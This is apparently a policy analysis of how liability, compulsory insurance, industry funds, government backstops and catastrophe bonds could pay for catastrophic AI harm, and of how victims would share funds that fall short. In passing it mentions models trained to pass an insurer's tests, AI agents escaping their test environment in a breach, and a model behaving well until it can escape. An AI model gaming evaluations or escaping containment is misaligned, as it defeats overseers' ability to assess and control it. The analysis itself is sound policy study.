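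#### Nuclear and cyber insurance

American Nuclear Insurers can recognise a dangerous plant, but this doesn't show that it has made any plant safer. The government regulator inspects the same plants and can shut them down, and no comparable group of American power reactors has operated with the insurer but without the regulator.

Cyber insurers probably did some good by demanding better passwords and backups. Their recovery after the losses of 2020 and 2021 is weak evidence of this, though, because insurers can also recover by raising prices and covering less. Insurance may also make companies less careful. Chen and colleagues (2022), whom Trout also cites, found signs of this moral hazard among companies that bought pollution insurance.

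These cases suggest that private insurers reduce accidents when they can see the risk and charge for it. It is doubtful that they can do either for frontier AI. Insurers also seem to work best alongside a regulator, so compulsory insurance looks more useful as an addition to safety rules than as a substitute for them.

### When safe and dangerous developers pay the same

Suppose two developers each have to buy $2 billion of cover. One has a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would use up the whole policy, and the other has a 1.5% chance. Their expected yearly claims are $10 million and $30 million, so an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $20 million, before adding its costs.

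The safer company might leave the pool if insurance were voluntary. A mandate makes it stay and in effect give its more dangerous rival $10 million a year. This keeps the insurer solvent, but it also makes the riskier business cheaper to run than it would be with accurate pricing. If the mutual had only a few members, a developer might see exactly whose risks it was paying for and object.

Weil would let insurers charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to open their models to testing. This could work well if testing reveals how safe the models are. But a developer could learn which tests its insurer uses and train its models to pass them. The insurer would then need surprise inspections and reports of near misses.

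### Small companies and open-weight models

Insurers suggested to Trout that smaller policies would cost 6% to 10% of their limit a year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A company worth a trillion dollars could easily pay that, but a start-up with $50 million of revenue couldn't. Trout would therefore restrict the mandate to frontier developers, or let the required amount of cover grow with a developer's activity.

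Weil argues that if a company can't afford the premium for its risks, the mandate is working as intended. That would be right if the premium equalled the company's expected harm. But if a company has a 0.1% yearly chance of using up a $2 billion policy, expected claims are $2 million a year, while the premium could be 60 times as much. Most of the difference pays for the insurer's capital and its uncertainty about the risk. A mandate could therefore close a small company whose benefits to society were much larger than its risks.

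An exemption based only on size could also excuse a small company that builds a dangerous model by modifying a larger company's. Basing the mandate on what a model can do would cover that company, but somebody would have to test its model first.

Open-weight developers publish the numerical parameters of their models, so anyone can download, change and run them. Weil would require a new insurance assessment whenever a developer moves from a closed service to open weights. The insurer would have good reason to charge more, because once the weights are public the developer can't recall the model or add a safeguard to existing copies. The insurer would also achieve very little by demanding fixes during the policy year.

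Annual cover also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer could buy one year's insurance, publish a model, and then close or let the policy lapse while people kept using it. To protect later victims, the law would have to require several years of cover at release. That could be extremely expensive for a university or nonprofit that gives its model away. The requirement would also not apply to a foreign developer that published its weights from a country with no mandate.

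These costs might be acceptable for a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but they are much harder to justify for the small open models that researchers use every day. A mandate would therefore need a capability threshold well above those models.

### What the law requires

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require inspection but does not appear to require insurance. Frontier developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to review their handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months.

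The bill's approach to liability is almost the opposite of Weil's. It would protect a licensed verifier from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The verifier could still lose its licence for poor work.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. By mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, which he hoped would be in November, with a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

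California has passed a verification law, SB 813. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the governor signed it on 9 September and that it became chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. An earlier version would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, but the legislature removed that presumption.

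The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't oblige any developer to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over AI harm, a developer's audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case. The developer may pay its own verifier, but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest conflict of interest, though a verifier may still be lenient to win repeat business. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to write the standards for verifiers. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

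Connecticut's new law sets up a pilot with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates can help a developer in court but don't fully protect it, according to Weil. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea. Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits, according to the privacy association IAPP.

None of these state measures requires insurance, and the FRONTIER Act could complicate a future mandate. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside assessment of catastrophic risks. On a plain reading, a state could probably still require a developer to hold $2 billion of cover. If the state also required the insurer to inspect the developer's safety practices, as Weil wants, the developer could argue that federal law forbids the inspection requirement.

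## Who should pay for losses that no insurer can cover?

Even the $2 billion policy that Trout favours would pay only 2% of a $100 billion loss. A legislature could charge the rest to the developer, its competitors, investors or taxpayers, or leave it with the victims. Congress faced this choice with nuclear power, and most proposals for AI borrow from its decision.

### How the United States divides the cost of a nuclear accident

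Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when supporters of nuclear power argued that companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit on their liability. It has since extended the Act to the end of 2065. If a large reactor released radiation today, the public's compensation would come from these sources in turn:

1. The site's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million, which is the most that insurers sell.
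2. Every owner of a large reactor then pays a retrospective premium, which falls due only after an accident at any one of the plants. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, so the 95 reactors in the scheme would provide about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner pays up to 5% more. That brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress decides whether anyone pays the rest.

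These sums come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The Act also channels liability to the reactor's owner, which must pay the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe radioactive release, the owner must waive most of its legal defences. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident.

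For losses above the cap, victims have a political commitment from Congress but no right to a particular sum. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress will "thoroughly review" the accident and take whatever action is necessary, but the Act names no source of funds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of the scheme, and CSIS writes that it stands behind the other two. Both descriptions could make the commitment sound firmer than it is.

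The retrospective premium gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. It does little to reward an owner's own precautions, because owners owe the same amount for each reactor, however safe it is. The money would also arrive slowly. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry, so collecting $15 billion would take more than six years.

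No accident has ever reached this second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. They promptly advanced living expenses to families who left and replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families.

Critics' main objection to the Act is that its liability cap subsidises nuclear power. The Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the owners' liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that the Act gives victims a secure source of money, which they would not have if they had to sue a bankrupt utility.

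The Price-Anderson Act has another drawback that an AI law could easily share. Because the Act covers nuclear claims, all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A family with a contaminated house can't claim on its home insurance if the nuclear fund runs out. If insurers excluded AI catastrophes from household policies for the same reason, victims would lose one of their few other sources of money.

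### Trout's version for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear approach to "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause or nearly cause catastrophic losses. He would change the developer's liability in three ways:

- Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a victim wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit it.
- Victims could sue only the developer. They could not sue a hospital that used the model or a company that adapted it.
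- The law would cap what the developer owes. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers take more care.

Making the developer the only defendant reduces litigation and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy. But it could make other companies careless. Trout expects a model's users to matter less for safety as models become more autonomous. That is plausible when an agent runs unsupervised for a week, but not when a hospital uses a model in a way the developer has forbidden. One remedy is to let the developer sue the hospital after paying the victims. Trout and colleagues note that schemes of this kind generally allow such claims.

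Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. If a developer has only $20 billion, a $200 billion cap takes nothing from victims, and compulsory insurance adds to what they can collect. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that society gains enough from AI to justify keeping premiums affordable.

The bankruptcy argument was stronger when he made it in 2024. Anthropic's market value is now well above $1 trillion, so a $200 billion cap could stop victims from recovering money they might otherwise get. Suppose a developer could pay $500 billion and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing that much harm. The cap lowers its expected liability from $500 million a year to $200 million. Unless the government covers losses above the cap, potential victims subsidize the developer by the $300 million difference.

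Trout thinks a cap above $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than work more carefully. But he argued in his 2025 article that competition may push developers to release products too fast and too widely. If so, a higher cap that made them do less could be an improvement.

The retrospective premium would be hard to copy in an AI law because there are so few developers. If five of them each paid the nuclear maximum of $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pledge $3 billion. OpenAI or Google could probably do that, but a start-up couldn't.

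The nuclear rules suggest a way to treat small companies. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays damages above the insured amount, up to a total of $560 million. A similar exemption would keep small AI developers in business, but a small company's model, unlike a small reactor, could be as dangerous as a large company's.

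### Making competitors pay

Friedman proposes that when one developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the shortfall. He models this on state guaranty funds, which other insurers finance. A court would first decide whether the developer is liable under ordinary law. The developer would normally pay until its money ran out. Its competitors would then divide the remainder according to the risk each poses, which a formula would estimate from computing power, model parameter counts and AI revenue.

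This could make developers more careful. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion won't spend $200 million a year to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, because that would save it only $100 million a year. If it had four equally risky competitors that could raise $60 billion between them, the precaution would also save each of them $75 million a year under Friedman's rule. If each competitor contributed $30 million a year to the cost, the developer would come out $20 million ahead and each competitor $45 million ahead.

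Reaching that bargain would not be easy, because each competitor would prefer the other three to pay, and all of them would have to check that the developer had taken the precaution. They might instead agree on common safety standards and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charged risky members more. Friedman points out that many large American law firms insure one another this way even though they compete for clients.

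The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies can police each other. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Trout cites a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI industry body would have less influence if no regulator could act on its warnings.

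#### Collusion and new companies

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would add an exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption is risky because an agreement to delay a dangerous model can look much like an agreement to delay a cheaper one. A regulator could approve each agreement beforehand, but Friedman relies on companies partly because regulators are slow.

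Shared liability would also give all developers an interest in defeating victims' claims. An engineer at a competing company might be the best person to testify that the defendant skipped an obvious test, but under Friedman's rule, that testimony could cost the engineer's employer billions of dollars.

Friedman's article contains little about companies that want to enter the industry. If a start-up had a 1% share of a $60 billion bill, it would owe $600 million for another developer's accident. Lawmakers could limit yearly payments, as they did for reactors, but victims would wait longer for their money. Established developers would also have a reason to keep a start-up out, because its accidents could cost them a great deal and it could pay little towards theirs. They could use strict industry safety standards to exclude it.

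If competitors pay only after a developer runs out of money, the developer has a strong reason to stay careful. But Friedman would consider making competitors pay earlier if the developer's collapse would itself be dangerous, for example because the company was close to a major safety breakthrough or because a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The developer could then repay its competitors over time. An official would have to decide during the disaster whether the collapse would be dangerous, and almost any developer could claim to be too important to fail.

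The four competitors might also be unable to raise $60 billion when victims needed it, because investors would probably sell shares in every AI company after a serious AI catastrophe.

### Making taxpayers pay

After the September 2001 attacks, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and some companies could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their bank loans. Major construction projects stopped. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 to bring insurers back to covering terrorism.

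Under TRIA, insurers must offer their commercial customers cover for terrorism. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack, each insurer pays a deductible, and the government reimburses most of its losses above that, up to a yearly ceiling. The government can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders, but it charges no premium in advance. Trout and colleagues therefore call the programme a straight subsidy, and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful.

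A government backstop that reimburses insurers does little directly for the victims of an uninsured loss. If a developer has a $500 million policy and causes $100 billion of harm, the government would help the insurer pay the $500 million, but victims would receive no more than they would without the backstop. They would benefit only if the backstop led insurers to sell much larger policies.

The promise might also limit the wider economic damage. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI. None of the schemes discussed here would compensate people for most of that wider loss. Some of the report's co-authors work for Aon, QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, which would probably gain from a government backstop, although listed authors don't necessarily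 endorse every claim.

#### CSIS's layered proposal

CSIS mentions a "TRIA-style backstop" in one passage, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers layers like those of Price-Anderson, in which private money would pay first, then an industry fund, and then the federal government. Trout and colleagues diagram an AI version but call its proportions illustrative. CSIS says their version has about $500 million of private money and an industry fund in the low tens of billions, but the $500 million and $13 billion in their report describe the nuclear scheme.

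The law would have to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might apply if terrorists used AI to cause a blackout, but probably not if a model caused the same blackout on its own.

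Under the backstop, a developer that expects taxpayers to bear the largest losses may take less care, even in years without a catastrophe. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private insurance grows as optimists expect. CSIS would delay the backstop until a national incident database shows what AI losses look like, which would at least help Congress set the layers sensibly.

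The best argument for a formal backstop is that the government would probably have to help anyway. It can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a vital industry collapse. If developers already expect a rescue, a formal scheme lets the government charge them for it and demand better security or more openness in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

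### Making investors pay

A catastrophe bond transfers a possible loss to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out how one could work for AI:

1. The developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return.
3. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, the separate company releases the money to pay for it and the investors lose some or all of what they put in. If nothing happens before the bond ends, they get their money back.

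The main advantage is that the money exists before the catastrophe. Victims don't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent, provided that the contract pays them and not the developer's other creditors.

Setting the money aside is also expensive. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, and that investors would want another four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The proposal suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same rates, $100 billion of bonds would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year.

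Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of AI companies, which many of the same investors hold shares in, so they may want a higher return on bonds that cover AI.

#### What should release the money?

The contract could release the money when a court awards damages above a certain amount. This ties the payment to real liability, but the court's decision could take years.

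A faster option is to use a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to a certain amount of computing power without permission. But it is hard to find a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might have met a condition based on AI agents escaping their test environment, although it caused no reported damage. A model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose might never meet that condition.

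A bond could also pay when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with everyone else. AI Frontiers suggests combining methods, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would protect victims if the developer went bankrupt before the court ruled, but they would still have to wait for the ruling.

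To encourage care, the proposal would tie each developer's payments to an independent safety rating. That brings back the problem of measuring how safe a developer is. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much by themselves, because developers know far more about their risks than investors do. They add that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But it might equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

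### One $100 billion loss

The table shows how much each party would pay, in billions of dollars, if one of five developers caused $100 billion of harm. The responsible developer has $20 billion that victims can collect, and its four competitors can raise $60 billion between them. Except where noted, the responsible developer has $500 million of insurance. All the victims win in court, and Congress provides only the relief that the scheme requires.

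| Scheme | Insurers and investors | Responsible developer | Other developers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 |
| Price-Anderson, with the nuclear industry's cap | 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0 | 83.7 |
| Trout's liability scheme, with a $200 billion cap and $2 billion of insurance | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Friedman's shared liability | 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 19.5 |
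| Terrorism-style backstop | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0.3 | 79.5 |
| Layered backstop | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 79.5 | 0 |
| $5 billion catastrophe bond | 5.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 74.5 |

In the Price-Anderson row, the five developers split the nuclear industry's $15.8 billion equally. In the terrorism-style row, the insurer pays the first $100 million of its policy and the government pays 80% of the rest. Under the layered backstop, the five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion industry fund, and the government pays everything above it.

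Copying the nuclear sums would leave these victims worse off than ordinary liability would, because the cap would let the responsible developer keep $16.8 billion. If the developer were rich enough to pay the whole $100 billion, ordinary liability would compensate victims in full, while the nuclear cap would leave them with $83.7 billion of uncompensated losses. A cap helps victims only if it guarantees them more money than they could otherwise have collected.

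The layered backstop pays victims in full, but taxpayers provide $79.5 billion while the responsible developer keeps $16 billion. Congress could reduce the taxpayers' share to $63.5 billion by making the developer use up its own money first. If competitors also paid as much as they could, as Friedman proposes, taxpayers would owe only $19.5 billion. That combination would expose developers to the cost of most of the harm they might cause, but it depends heavily on the competitors still having $60 billion after the catastrophe.

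### Charging for disasters before they happen

No later payment could make up for the deaths of a million people, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he imagines a system that does limited harm but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. A court could turn this into an award as follows:

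1. It multiplies the chance by the number of deaths, which gives 100 expected deaths.
2. It puts a value on them. At $10 million each, a figure American regulators use, they come to $1 billion. (Courts usually award less for a death.)
3. It spreads the $1 billion over the smaller cases that the same danger is likely to produce. If there are ten such cases and they share it equally, the developer pays an extra $100 million in each.

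Weil would add more to the damages in a case if the precautions that could have prevented the harm would also have reduced the risk of disaster. He would judge the risk by what the developer should have known when it released the system, because by the time of the trial everyone knows that the disaster didn't happen.

The punitive damages would cover only harm too large to insure. Weil says existing insurance policies reach about $10 billion, and he would start with a low threshold for uninsurable harm. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of insurance would face punitive damages only for the risk of losses above that amount.

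The scheme could encourage care, but it sets aside no money for the people a catastrophe would kill or injure, because the extra $100 million goes to whoever suffered the smaller accident.

#### Would the Constitution allow it?

An extra $100 million for a victim who lost $1 million would far exceed the ratios accepted in *State Farm v. Campbell*. A state legislature could relax the courts' usual requirement of malice or recklessness, but it can't override the constitutional limit.

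#### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil's example also includes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that adds 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, which is 80 times the amount for the risk of a million deaths. If an expert persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was one in ten million, that $80 billion would fall to $8 billion. The jury could not use past data to tell which estimate was right.

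Weil expects each side's experts to dispute the numbers. He thinks juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That works if the developer can pay the awards in full. If a jury awards $80 billion against a company with $20 billion, the company pays only a quarter and the judgment-proof problem returns.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula in which punitive damages rise with the number of danger signs an accident shows. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary, and many of the signs are matters of degree. He would rather have experts develop better estimates, which a legislature could later write into law.

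Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that useful near misses may be hard to find, because a model that behaved well until it could escape might not cause any. He also thinks that unpredictable awards send developers a confusing signal, and that some developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on research.

### Asking experts to set the price

Trout proposes that the government charge developers before any accident happens. Every developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would take over liability for disasters that no insurer can cover. If a run had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

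A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be. It would also survey experts, including those who work for the developers, about how likely each type is, usually once a year. Experts have little reason to answer carefully when nobody can check their answers, so Trout would pay them using the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

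Suppose the survey asks whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a biological disaster. Each expert answers yes or no and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An answer's score is:

log(share of experts who gave it ÷ average share that experts predicted)

Suppose 40% of experts say "yes" and 60% say "no", but their average predictions (geometric means) were 25% and 75%. "Yes" then scores about 0.47 and "no" about −0.22. Experts also earn money for predicting the others' answers accurately.

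This can encourage honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. An expert who believes the answer is yes will expect the group to underestimate how many people will say yes, so the expert can expect the highest payment from saying yes. But this works only if the expert expects enough of the others to be honest.

Developers would want to understate the risk to keep their fees down. Trout would make sure that most respondents were independent, fine experts who coordinated their answers, and reward people who reported them. He might also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, but the developer would then have a new incentive to exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models to raise their fees.

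A more basic problem is that the method rewards sincere opinions, whether or not they are correct. If most experts make the same mistake, they can earn money by reporting it honestly, and nothing may reveal the mistake until a disaster happens. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fee might not reward careful developers either. Trout criticises the government's old fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, so operators had no reason to run it more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. In the AXRP interview, Weil makes a similar objection to taxing AI models by size. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of equal size can be very different. The survey could include questions about each developer's safeguards, but independent experts would need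 access to judge them.

A government that takes over companies' liability needs another way to keep them careful. The American government covers the contractors that run its nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident in liability to the public. It can still fine them for safety violations, and their employees can face criminal penalties.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. In the formula's standard form, the government would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but nothing if one developer gave $4 million. This would encourage developers to fund research that all of them need, but they could cheat by agreeing to support each other's projects.

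The government's promise to pay is worthless in the case of human extinction, because the government would be gone too. The fee then works only as a tax on risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed the most extreme version, which he calls apocalypse insurance. Developers would pay in advance for the chance that they kill everyone, since nobody could collect afterwards. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance would cost $10 for each person alive, or $80 billion in total. A 1% chance would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output, so a developer that put its own risk that high could not afford to operate.

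## How would victims share too little money?

If the money runs out before every victim has been paid, legal rules determine who goes unpaid. Suppose an AI catastrophe injures 10,000 people, who lose $4 million each, and disrupts 6,000 businesses, which lose $10 million each. The injury claims total $40 billion and the business losses total $60 billion, but the developer and its insurers can pay only $10 billion between them.

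### Three ways to divide $10 billion

Under a first-come rule, whoever settles or wins first collects in full. Texas comes close to this by letting an insurer settle with some victims even if that leaves nothing for the others. Businesses would probably be among the first to collect, because they have lawyers and accounts that show their losses, while some of the injured would still be in hospital. If the businesses came first, paying 1,000 of them would use up all the money.

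A court that takes control of the fund would normally pay everyone the same percentage of their claim. With $10 billion for $100 billion of claims, each claimant would get 10%.

A statute could instead require injury claims to be paid before claims for economic loss. The $10 billion would then pay injured people 25% of their losses and businesses nothing. The amended Vienna Convention on nuclear damage gives death and injury claims this kind of priority.

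International shipping law combines the last two rules. It reserves one sum for death and injury claims. Any of these claims left unpaid then share a second sum equally with property claims. The last row of the table assumes that each sum is $5 billion.

| Rule | Each injured person receives | Each business receives |
|---|---|---|
| First come, businesses first | $0 | $10 million for 1,000 of them, $0 for the rest |
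| Equal percentages | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Injury first | $1 million | $0 |
| Mixed | $684,000 | $526,000 |

Paying injured people first seems fairer in most cases than paying every victim the same percentage of their claim, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies but people can't spread the risk to their own bodies. The rule can be harsh, though, since it would pay someone with a sprained wrist before a family whose restaurant has closed for good. The mixed rule reduces this problem, but each injured person would receive about $316,000 less.

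Under German law, if a compulsory insurance limit is too small to cover every claim, the first money goes to injured people who can't get compensation elsewhere, and claims that other insurers have taken over rank near the end. Suppose health insurers have already paid $15 billion of the $40 billion in losses. If the $10 billion fund is shared in proportion to claims, they get $3.75 billion. Under the German order they get nothing, and the injured people receive all $10 billion towards their remaining $25 billion of losses.

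Germany also sets separate minimum cover for each type of loss. For motor insurance, the minimums are €7.5 million for injury, €1.22 million for property and €50,000 for pure economic loss, according to BaFin, the country's financial regulator. An AI mandate could do the same, so that business claims would not use up the money for injuries.

Some victims need payments for life. In a 2006 judgment that DGUV (2007) reported, Germany's Federal Court of Justice counted future pensions at their present value when deciding whether a policy limit was too small. Without such a rule, an insurer could pay every lump sum in full and run out of money for a paralysed victim ten years later.

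### Why insurance money is worth more to victims than company money

If the $10 billion is the developer's own, victims share it with the developer's other creditors. An American bankruptcy court stops individual lawsuits and first pays lenders who hold collateral, out of that collateral. It then pays the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes. Injured people usually rank after all of these, alongside suppliers and bondholders, and have no priority over businesses that lost money.

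Suppliers' claims could greatly reduce what an AI developer's victims recover, because the largest developers have committed to spend so much on computing power. If a bankrupt developer broke one of these contracts and owed the supplier $100 billion in damages, total claims would double and everyone would recover 5% of their claim instead of 10%. The supplier would have to subtract from its claim whatever it could earn by renting the computers to someone else, but demand might be weak after an AI catastrophe.

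Courts generally keep the proceeds of a liability policy for the people with claims under it, so the developer's suppliers couldn't share in them. An extra $1 billion of liability insurance would therefore probably help victims more than an extra $1 billion in the developer's bank account.

### Which losses count?

Tort law excludes many business losses before anyone divides the fund. Courts in the United States and England usually reject negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

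In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), workmen cut a cable and left a steel factory without power for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for metal that spoiled in its furnace and for the lost profit on that metal. It refused to award the lost profit on four more batches the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on.

A blackout caused by AI would produce the same split on a much larger scale. A factory whose equipment burned out could claim, but a shop that closed for a month probably couldn't. If $50 billion of the $60 billion in business losses is purely economic and therefore excluded, total claims fall from $100 billion to $50 billion. If all remaining claimants are paid the same percentage, they receive 20% of their claims, and each injured person gets $800,000 instead of $400,000.

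Courts exclude these losses mainly because one accident can cost almost anyone money, so liability would have no obvious end. Legislatures sometimes make exceptions. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets a business claim profits it lost because of a spill, even if no oil touched its property. A similar clause in an AI law would help the shop, but if every victim were paid the same percentage of their claim, the injured would again receive $400,000.

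#### Proving causation

Injured people can also lose their claims if they can't prove what made them ill. Suppose a model helps terrorists release a toxin that causes a disease people also get naturally. In the affected city, 1,000 people would have fallen ill anyway, and the toxin adds 500 cases. Each of the 1,500 patients has a one-in-three chance of being a victim of the attack.

American courts normally ask whether the attack more likely than not caused the illness. Without better medical evidence, all 1,500 patients would lose, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being one of the 500 real victims. If the toxin had added 1,500 cases instead, each of the 2,500 patients would have a 60% chance of being a victim, and they could all win. The victims would also have to show that the AI model made a difference to the attack, which is hard if the terrorists used several models and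 a textbook.

### Can victims claim directly from the insurer?

In most American states, a victim has to win against the policyholder before suing the insurer. Wisconsin and Puerto Rico are among the exceptions. Britain lets victims of an insolvent company claim from its liability insurer, but they generally get only the rights the company had. A direct claim can save years if the developer is bankrupt or abroad.

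The insurer may also be able to refuse a claim because its own customer deceived it. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover, and a developer buys a $5 billion policy after hiding tests in which its agents escaped. Under ordinary insurance law, the insurer could often cancel the policy and owe the victims nothing.

Compulsory insurance laws often limit that defence. In Germany, the insurer would still owe the victims the compulsory $2 billion, minus whatever they could get from another insurer or from social insurance. It could then try to recover the money from the developer. Many American motor insurance laws similarly protect victims up to the state's minimum amount.

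An AI mandate would need an express clause like this, or the most dishonest developers would leave their victims with the least insurance. If the developer is bankrupt, the insurer bears the cost of the deception, so it has more reason to check what developers tell it. It would also charge honest developers higher premiums to cover some of the risk.

### Britain's law for self-driving vehicles

Britain has already enacted an insurer-pays-first rule for one kind of AI. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if a self-driving car hits a cyclist because of faulty software, the claim works like this:

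1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer, and has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident. Nobody has to prove carelessness.
2. The insurer pays for the injuries and the bicycle, minus a reduction if the cyclist was partly to blame.
3. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. If it recovers more than it paid, the cyclist gets the difference.

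The insurer can't use policy terms to avoid paying the cyclist. If the car's owner had ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer would still pay and could then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allowed. But it could refuse to pay for the owner's injuries if the policy excluded them. The Act covers death, injury and property damage, so it wouldn't compensate a shop that lost sales while police closed the road. It caps the insurer's liability for property damage but not for injuries.

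These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they have covered few vehicles, if any. They apply only to vehicles the government has listed as self-driving, and in May 2026 its page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still showed none. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, with a safety driver in each car. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover these cars, because it applies only when nobody needs to monitor the vehicle. If so, a cyclist injured by one would need to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

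Britain has also invited applications to run pilots without a safety driver. According to Mondaq's *Self driving vehicles take to the road*, those vehicles would have to be on the list, so the insurer-first rule should apply to them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the list with an authorisation system and keeps the insurer's duty to pay. The government plans to have the full regulations ready in late 2027.

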